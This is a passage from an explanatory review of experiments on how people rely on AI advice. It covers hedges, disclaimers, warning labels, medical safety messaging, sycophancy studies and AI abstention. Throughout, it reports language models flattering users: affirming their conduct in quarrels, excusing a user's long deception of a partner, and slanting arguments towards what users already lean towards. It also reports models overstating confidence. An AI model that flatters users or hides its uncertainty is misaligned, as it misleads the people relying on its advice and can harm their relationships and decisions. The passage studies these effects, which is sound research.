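share of unhedged answers that are right = (0.90 × 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90

Ada, who gets 60 per cent of questions right alone, can follow the 80 unhedged answers and work out the other 20 herself. If those 20 are no harder for her than the rest, she gets 72 + 12 = 84 right, four more than by following the AI every time. Someone who gets only 30 per cent right alone should ignore the hedges, because working out those 20 questions would lower the total to 78. Hedges therefore help people who can beat the AI's 40 per cent on the hedged questions, from their own knowledge or by looking things up. But they also make the 8 wrong unhedged answers look safer. A model that hedged equally often on right and wrong answers would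 leave both groups at 80 per cent, and its hedges would be no more informative than the banner.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes between how accurately a model's confidence reflects its overall error rate and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The paper reviews measurements of the second, which researchers score by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, using a method that measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. The hedges in the example above would score 0.75, so they are about as informative as signals that researchers can already extract from models.

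The words models actually use are often less informative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94 per cent regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models hedge little because they tend towards helpful, decisive-sounding answers. It describes another study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when people may need the explanation most. Newer models may hedge better than those in the 2023 study, but a useful signal inside a model helps users only if it appears in the text.

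### Words of doubt in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how people respond to hedges by asking 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four answers were right and four were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the doubt was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw the answers without doubt, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

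| | Same answer as the AI | Right answers overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

Doubt expressed in the first person reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Doubt expressed impersonally had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. People who saw the first-person wording more often attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, while those who saw the impersonal wording more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting evidence. This may be why the first-person wording did more to discourage people from relying on the answer.

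The benefit is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have worked by making people check the answers. People in the first-person group said they had searched for themselves on 34.1 per cent of the questions with a hedged answer, compared with 23.0 per cent of the others. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so checking was often useful.

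Hedging would help less with a more accurate AI, and might do harm. Impersonal hedges lowered users' accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong. On those figures, such a hedge does more good than harm only if more than 11.7 / (11.7 + 15.2), or about 43 per cent, of the hedged answers are wrong. For first-person hedges the threshold is roughly 30 per cent. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time and hedges at random falls below both thresholds, since only 20 per cent of its hedged answers are wrong. The selective model in the earlier example exceeds both, since 60 per cent of its hedged answers are wrong. These thresholds come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

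Seeing first-person doubt in some answers may also have made people warier of answers that expressed no doubt. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent for people who never saw any doubt. There was no such difference with the impersonal wording.

The people without AI still did best, and they also finished faster. They used their own web searches for about 93 per cent of their answers, compared with 19 per cent for people who saw the AI's answers with no stated uncertainty. The AI was wrong half the time, so relying on it instead of searching made people less accurate, and hedging only partly offset this.

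### Matching the words to the model's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which ordinary users never see. The 301 participants read answers, each with an explanation, to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

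People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence in the answers, even when they didn't make the answers more accurate. The researchers then had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, at three different lengths. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

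People may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers selected them so that the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the improvement the hedging calculation depends on. But the study mainly measured what people believed about an answer, and a better-informed belief doesn't always change a decision.

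Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three other ways of showing uncertainty in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* and found no gain in accuracy from any of them. Following the design by Kim and colleagues, they gave 192 people eight medical questions. One group saw GPT-4o mini's answers with a single uncertainty score. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against each answer, with a score for every argument. A third saw the model's uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw the answers alone.

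None of the three displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7 per cent without them and between 61.7 and 64.8 per cent with them. The highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent, and this increase did not depend reliably on whether the AI was right. People who saw the diagram opened links on 31.8 per cent of questions, compared with 55.7 per cent for people who saw only the answers, and ran fewer web searches. A detailed display of the model's uncertainty may make people feel that someone has already checked the answer.

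With 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It used the model's own uncertainty figures, which often overstate confidence in wrong answers, so it tested uncertainty displays much as developers could build them now. These displays did not help, whereas in the earlier study, randomly placed hedges worded "I'm not sure" did. The plain admission may have prompted people to look elsewhere, while a number or a coloured word gives them something more to interpret.

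### Disclaimers on every answer

A fixed disclaimer can help only if it leads users to check the advice themselves. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with two other remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was good or bad.

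One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that ended with a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it.

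| | Logic: bad advice followed | Logic: good advice rejected | Jars: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and leaving out the answer both reduced over-reliance, but both also seemed to make people reject more good advice. The increase in rejections was not statistically significant, though it would matter a great deal if it were real. In 100 disagreements where the AI was right 80 times, the observed rates imply that highlighting would lead people to follow about 4 fewer bad answers and reject 11 more good ones. In the jar task, leaving out the answer clearly increased under-reliance, perhaps because people didn't think the arithmetic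 was worth the trouble. With highlighting, people adopted a helpful estimate in full 30 per cent of the time instead of 47.

The plain disclaimer worked best on the logic questions. People who saw it were 1.62 times as likely to follow good advice as bad, compared with 1.17 times for people who saw the advice alone. It was also the only version in which following bad advice raised people's confidence less than following good advice did. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the disclaimer made them move less towards the advice, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it. One explanation is that people can reread a logic question and find the flaw in an argument, but can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar.

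This is weaker support for disclaimers than it looks. The improvement on the logic questions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and final accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which makes people think harder than they would if they asked a chatbot straight away. They also saw the disclaimer only four times, and someone who has read it under a thousand answers may no longer notice it.

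*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports another result that narrowly missed statistical significance, from a trial in a Canadian university course on databases. Students were given a tutor built on GPT-4, and 199 completed the assignment. For half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check its accuracy. Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor handled the question badly, and scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while students' confidence rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale.

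Students who saw the reminder lost 0.05 on average, compared with 0.14 for the others, and changed fewer of their answers (1.04 compared with 1.26). Bo, Kumar and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance, but both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.19). Because the advice on this question tended to mislead, the trial could hardly have detected students rejecting good advice. The clearest effect was that students who saw the reminder wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which may mean that they explained their problem more carefully.

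Some students didn't want to be responsible for checking the tutor. One asked for a guarantee that any mistakes would count against the tutor, and others said they trusted it because their instructor had approved it. Trust in an official-looking source may weaken the effect of its disclaimer.

Short, familiar warnings have done no better. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on how people respond to AI errors in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not reliably change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that warning people about AI as a source made them more sceptical of it in general, but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. The reviewers conclude that general warnings are among the easiest remedies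 to introduce and have the weakest and most mixed effects. Skitka got a similar result with the word "Verify" in the flight simulator. The British trial of personal advice cautioned all its participants, so it can't show what difference a caution makes.

### Explanations, sources and known weak spots

If warnings help mainly by prompting people to check answers, making answers easier to check might help more. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also reports a controlled experiment with 308 people that separated the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies in an answer. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or whose explanations contradicted themselves.

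Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation makes it feel complete without making it easier to check. This fits with what Steyvers and colleagues found, that extra length increases confidence but not accuracy. Sources don't always help, though. Chanda and colleagues found that some dermatologists thought a source supported a wrong answer.

A warning can also name the kinds of questions a system tends to get wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of tasks. Like a selective hedge, such a description applies to only some answers. For the woman with the job offer, "I often get the tax rules of other states wrong" would be more useful than "I can make mistakes". But someone has to find out where the model fails and update the description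 as the model changes.

### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

A chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel may be harder to resist than one that gets a fact wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warnings help here. Each of their 2,610 participants had been in a real conflict, for example over leaving somebody out or interfering in another person's business. Participants discussed the conflict in eight exchanges with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified.

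Every group except the control group saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest version read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second also identified the chatbot as AI, but warned that "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third added to the second that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they thought they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves.

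The table gives differences from the control group in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect.

| | "AI, not human" | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | none detectable | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | none detectable | −0.11 | −0.11 |
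| Perceived objectivity | none detectable | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | none detectable | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The mildest label had no detectable effect on any measure. This isn't surprising, since people probably knew they were talking to a chatbot. The two sharper labels reduced trust slightly, but none of the differences in the last two rows was statistically significant. People warned that the chatbot might flatter them were about as sure of themselves, and about as willing to apologise, as people who read no warning.

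The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The strongest label lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they had been right by almost as much, 0.09, though only the first effect is statistically significant. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had decided in advance that an improvement of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. For people's belief that they had been right, the margins of error for the two sharper labels extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so the experiment can't rule out a useful effect. The evidence against a useful effect on willingness to repair the relationship is stronger, because the margin for the strongest label excludes any improvement above 0.09. The experiment also recorded only what people said they intended to do, not whether they apologised.

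Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a label affects what people think of the chatbot when they stop to judge it, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. Their data fit this, because none of the labels made people feel less understood. The second is that people may accept that flattery sways users in general but doubt that it sways them. The third is that a label may give people the false sense that they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more. Puppart and Aru's experiment with Estonian pupils, one of the two studies cited for this idea, offers little support, since the longer text seems to have made pupils warier of ChatGPT.

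The experiment didn't test these explanations against one another, and the hedging calculation suggests another, that even a user who takes the warning seriously has little to correct their judgment with. A banner that covers the whole conversation doesn't show which of the eight replies were flattery or supply what the chatbot left out, such as how the friend might see the quarrel. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues also propose changing the model's behaviour, such as by having it present several perspectives or ask questions before offering support.

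According to the paper, recent proposals on the social use of chatbots nevertheless focus on telling users that they are talking to AI. The paper cites California's Senate Bill 243 of 2025, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, on features of AI companions considered unsafe for minors. The experiment gives no reason to expect that such a label, by itself, will protect people from flattering advice, but it can still prevent users from mistaking a chatbot for a person. The experiment also doesn't show how labels affect children or people who have talked to the same companion for months, since its participants had one short conversation and most were between 25 and 44.

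Telling people about a chatbot's limits also doesn't necessarily settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though correct information was available elsewhere on the site.

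### How often models warn or refer people to professionals

Two audits of medical answers appear to contradict each other. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, to 0.97 per cent for the 2025 models. Models released between 2022 and 2025 were asked 500 health questions, three times each. Yet *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found that 97 per cent of 908 answers from four models in July 2025 told the user to consult a medical professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse.

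The audits counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model is not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice, and deliberately excluded advice to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues counted both and graded each answer by the strongest form it contained. xAI's Grok 3, which appears in both audits, gave no disclaimers in the first but explicitly or urgently referred users to a professional in 89 per cent of its answers in the second. The questions also differed, since the first audit used common web searches about health and the second used patients' written descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms, addressed to doctors. So by 2025 these models had largely stopped saying they were not doctors, but they still usually advised users to see one.

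The decline in disclaimers was uneven. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 per cent of its answers about medicine safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can be dangerous. Sharma and colleagues also report a fall from 19.6 to 1.05 per cent for questions about medical images. The 1.05 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 68.8 per cent of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. The downward trend in answers to written questions is better supported.

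The experiments suggest that the lost disclaimers did little, so the decline may not matter much. Referrals are different because they tell people what to do next. But when nearly every answer advises seeing a doctor, people may learn to skip that advice, as with a banner, and miss it when it matters. If they follow it every time, they may fill surgeries with minor complaints. Reis and colleagues judged that online advice would be enough at first for about a third of the patients, yet the models sent most of these to a doctor too.

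Urgent referrals were much more selective. The models told users to seek care urgently in 213 answers, and only 15 of these went to patients with low-urgency problems. All but 4 of the 160 answers to the most urgent cases gave an explicit referral. A user who knew this could reasonably treat "go to the emergency department" as evidence that a problem is urgent. The language model GPT-4o graded the answers, and for some models its grades agreed only moderately with doctors' grades. The audit also didn't check whether the rest of the medical advice was right.

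Neither audit covers models released after mid-2025, and both tested the models through their APIs, where answers may differ from those in the consumer apps. Okumura's tests of more recent models on policy questions suggest that the models' caution still depends heavily on how people ask.

### Whether a disclaimer can raise trust by seeming honest

A warning could make people trust an AI system more if they take "I may be wrong" as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026) argues this in *The Transparency Trap*, based on a survey in which 52 people rated short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. Some paragraphs carried a disclaimer, in small type, in bold or at the top.

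The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. This measure is doubtful, because people reported an average influence of 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the most influential version. The survey's reported results compare trust between subjects and between writing styles, but not between paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, which is the comparison needed to support the argument. The support comes instead from written comments, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

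Larger experiments found no such increase on average. In the study by Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt had almost no effect on how trustworthy people thought the system was (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.90 without it), but it made them less willing to use the system. The sharper labels tested by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues reduced trust. Bo, Wan and Anderson found that people rated advice as less helpful when it came with a disclaimer. A minority may react the other way without changing the average, and a few of Kim's participants thought the AI expressed doubt to seem thoughtful or protect its credibility. But there is no good evidence that disclaimers generally make people trust a chatbot more.

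Telling users what an AI system is meant to do can raise their expectations of it. In the classroom trial, the researchers also showed some students the tutor's instructions or a summary of its goals before they used it. The summary described the hints, clarifications and good learning strategies the tutor would offer, but not how often it would be wrong. These students' ratings of how helpful the tutor would be rose by 0.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.03 for students who read an unrelated text. After they had used the tutor, their ratings fell by 1.28 points, compared with 0.83 for the others.

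## Experiments on models that agree, hold back or leave the choice to the user

Besides adding warnings, which leave the advice unchanged, developers can make a model agree with users less, abstain on some questions, or leave more of the decision to users.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. To limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong dose of medicine, it asks models to express uncertainty and to give users "the information they need to make their own informed decisions". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier version, adds that models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. These rules favour deference to the user's right to decide but not to the user's opinion, because a model that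 agrees with whatever a person already thinks may leave out information they need.

OpenAI has since written rules about reliance. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a section added in October 2025 discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, with examples about relationship advice and loneliness. The section belongs to the highest level of rules, which neither users nor app developers can override. Emotional reliance is a different problem from following bad advice, though one person can easily have both. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

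A company's written rules show how it intends its models to behave, but both of the main published examples acknowledge that models can fall short of them. OpenAI's document says that its models do not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which plays a large part in training the Claude models, says that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Experiments are needed to find out how models behave and how that affects the people they advise.

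### Models that take the user's side

The best-known experiments on sycophancy concern quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often models endorse what a user has done. Earlier research had mostly counted agreement with factual claims, which misses a good deal of flattery. For example, if a user writes that they did something wrong, a reply that they did what was right for them both contradicts and flatters them.

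The researchers gave 11 models 11,587 prompts: general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Another language model then classified each answer by whether it affirmed the user's action. The main reported result is that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This must mean percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On the general questions, people affirmed the action 39 per cent of the time and models, by the same reading, about 87 per cent. On the Reddit posts, models affirmed it 51 per cent of the time.

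Both comparisons need some care, because the researchers got the zero by picking disputes in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the rates leave out answers that took no explicit side. On the general questions, the typical model took a side in only 885 of 3,027 answers, so the 87 per cent describes less than a third of its advice. Still, the models endorsed a lot of conduct that most people would not. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

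Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight exchanges with a live model. Hidden instructions made the model either sycophantic, at about the rate of commercial chatbots, or critical. The table shows the differences between people who received the sycophantic version and those who received the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

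| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. These are stated intentions, but the researchers also had people write a message to the other person in the imagined dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

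After the live chat, people rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. A warm, human-sounding style made no difference to its influence. When a label led people to believe that an AI had written a reply, they trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. Similarly, warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot slightly lowered trust but did not detectably reduce its influence.

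One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective. Someone who has left a friend out of a party may need that perspective, and can't get it from a model that was given one side of the story and discusses only that side.

It is harder to say how much of this was over-reliance. In the imagined disputes, outside readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so becoming surer of being right was a mistake by that standard. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some of those 800 people had probably done nothing wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper, explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly so that participants' opinions could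 shift.

### Thirty decisions with an ordinary chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and found that chatbots pulled people back from the way they already leaned. If flattery makes people surer of themselves, chatbots should have pushed them further that way.

The study used 30 tasks from existing research, most of them with real money at stake. Some had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on the person's values, such as how much of a $3 payment to send to a stranger. For each of ten tasks, participants stated which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary version resembled ChatGPT, and a more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people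 feel confident about the way they were leaning.

The ordinary version of the chatbot was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments for and against the possible choices and had a language model check which came up in each conversation. An argument was 29 percentage points more likely to come up when it supported the participant's leaning, and 62 per cent of the arguments the chatbot raised supported that leaning.

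To measure its influence, the researchers compared people who leaned towards a high answer (a generous gift, say) with people who leaned towards a low one. Without a chatbot, the average choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of the first group by 0.113 and raised those of the second by 0.103:

change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

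The gap therefore shrank by about a fifth. If one group would have sent the stranger $2 on average and the other $1, a change of that size would leave them at roughly $1.90 and $1.10. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by only 0.033, which is indistinguishable from no change. So the extra sycophancy pulled people back towards their leanings, but it did not drive them further apart than they would have been on their own.

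The estimate pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. It did not differ reliably between tasks with and without right answers, or between moral and other tasks. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed any evidence of people moving apart, and that evidence was weak.

Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 per cent predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart, but it brought them closer together. The experts had just answered a question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have influenced their predictions. The survey also used a slightly different measure, on which the convergence is smaller, at 0.134 standard deviations. Three of the tasks offered only two options. If nearly everyone who leans towards an option would have chosen it anyway, any disturbance, even confusion, can only move choices the other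 way, which would look like convergence. For those tasks, the measure therefore used people's certainty instead of their choices. The smaller number is probably the better guide to how far the chatbot changed people's minds.

In tasks with a right answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller, a modest but real gain that counts against the idea that the chatbot merely confused them. In the other tasks, they grew more confident that they had chosen well, but the data can't confirm that they had. People with different values ought to give different amounts to a stranger, for example, so convergence isn't necessarily an improvement. The paper's conclusion that AI advice tends to improve judgment is therefore better supported for tasks with a right answer, such as the tax bill, than for tasks that depend on personal values.

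### How people might see through flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people treat a chatbot's advice as they might treat praise from a polite colleague. They expect some flattery, subtract it, and learn from what is left. In a simplified form of this account, a reply reflects the evidence plus a slant towards the user's leaning, so

what the user infers = evidence + (actual slant − expected slant)

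Suppose the evidence counts slightly against taking the job in the other city, at −1 on a scale where positive numbers favour the move. The chatbot shifts its answer by 3 points towards whatever the user seems to want. The woman who wants to get away receives an answer of +2, subtracts the 3 points of flattery she expected, and infers −1. Somebody with the same offer who would rather stay receives −4, adds 3, and also infers −1. Their decisions move closer together because both learn the same thing about the evidence, despite wanting different outcomes.

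If the developer doubles the slant to 6 and neither person realises, both still correct for a slant of 3. The woman gets +5 and infers +2, while the other person gets −7 and infers −4, so each mistakes some of the flattery for evidence. This matches the experiment with the more sycophantic chatbot, whose users heard supporting arguments 77 per cent of the time. Its slant was probably larger than anything the participants were used to.

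Several results fit the account. People who used AI tools at least weekly, who should know best what to expect, converged more than the rest. Convergence was also greater when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments or more objective facts. If people had just counted arguments, they should have moved further in the direction they were leaning, because they heard 62 supporting arguments for every 38 opposing ones. Objections could have carried extra weight because people hadn't thought of them, but supporting and opposing arguments seemed to matter about equally. Longer conversations did not produce more convergence, so extra time to think is an unlikely explanation.

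These are mostly correlations, though, and frequent users may differ from other people in many ways. Nobody asked the participants how much flattery they expected. Stanford University reports that participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic and critical models as equally objective, which would be surprising if they were correcting for a slant. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on that study, thinks users know that models flatter them but not that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. Such users would discount compliments and still become more certain that they had been right.

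### Why the two papers disagree

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Sycophantic model against a critical one | Ordinary and more sycophantic chatbots against no chatbot |
| Decision | A dispute, imagined or from the person's own past | 30 set tasks, most of them paid |
| Strength of the sycophancy | About that of commercial models | About that of commercial models, and well above it |
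| Outcome | Feeling in the right and intentions to make amends | Final choices |

The choice of comparison group best explains why the papers' results differ. In the live experiment, the published differences imply that people's average belief that they had been right was about 5.2 out of 7 after the sycophantic chat and 4.2 after the critical one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and nobody measured this belief without a chat. If it would have been 4.2 without one, the sycophantic model raised it, but if it would have been 5.2, the sycophantic model had no effect and the critical model lowered it. Their result therefore concerns the difference between two kinds of advice. The papers agree on that question, since Conlon and Schwardmann also found that more sycophancy moved people towards what they were already inclined to do.

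The kind of decision probably matters too. In the set tasks, the chatbot had the whole problem and could supply a calculation or argument the person had missed. In a quarrel, it has only one party's account, so its advice contains less useful information once the user discounts the flattery. The moral tasks among the thirty don't settle this, because deciding how much to give a stranger threatens a person's self-image less than deciding whether they wronged a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects in matters closer to people's identity.

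The choice of outcome measure seems to explain less. Their participants also rated how sure they were that the side they had leaned towards was right, and the ordinary chatbot did not make these ratings diverge. Measuring attitudes instead of choices would therefore probably not have reversed the finding on these tasks.

Other studies they summarise have mixed results. Rathje and colleagues studied four highly polarised political issues and found that standard models did not shift attitudes, while models built to flatter or contradict sometimes did. Batista and Griffiths used a classic reasoning puzzle and found signs that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that one is right. An experiment that gave people with real conflicts an ordinary chatbot, a critical one or none would settle most of the disagreement.

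The papers also differ on whether the market will make the problem worse. Cheng and colleagues argue that it will, because users prefer models that flatter them and companies train models on users' ratings. But people in the thirty-task experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were, if anything, less willing to use it again. Both findings make sense if people like some agreement but tire of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favoured the user's leaning, but about three quarters did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and this tendency has shown no upward trend since 2024. These results are reassuring about advice on savings and taxes, but less so about advice on quarrels, which the messages did not cover.

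Some of the slant may be easy to remove. The Stanford researchers found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

### An adviser that sometimes gives no advice

Abstention is the most drastic way for a model to hold back, because the user gets no advice at all. Engineers have worked for years on when a model should abstain, but much less on how users react to it. Earlier studies of refusals on safety grounds found mainly that people dislike them.

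Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with help from a language model. The AI advised on every decision in one condition and withheld advice on some in the other, where participants knew that it advised selectively. Participants did not learn whether they or the AI had been right, just as savers may not find out for years.

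The researchers randomly assigned people to these two conditions and randomly chose which decisions went without advice. Whenever the AI gave advice, it was sound, so any difference in how people took it came from their experience of a selective adviser, not from better advice.

Abstention made participants who considered themselves expert in finance more likely to accept the advice that the AI did give. It tended to make those who thought they knew little less likely to accept it, though this effect was less clear. Participants rated their own expertise, and nobody checked the ratings against qualifications.

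Wolczynski and colleagues explain the split by mental effort. A confident person who gets a recommendation on every decision has to weigh each one against their own opinion, which becomes tiring. Self-rated experts whose adviser never abstained accepted less of its advice as the decisions went on, although the advice stayed good. Abstention slowed this decline. In an earlier field study that the paper cites, radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI tool's recommendations because reconciling them with their own readings was too demanding. Abstention doesn't spare novices effort in the same way, because the hard part for them is the decision itself. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the split, because the experiment randomised abstention but only measured effort.

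The experts may also have responded this way because they knew the adviser was selective and assumed that any advice it gave had passed some test. That assumption was false here, since advice was withheld at random, but it did no harm because all the advice given was sound. With an AI that is sometimes wrong, the same assumption would lead people to accept more of its errors. In an exploratory analysis, self-rated experts made more accurate decisions with the selective adviser, which counts as less under-reliance, but the experiment could not show how abstention affects over-reliance.

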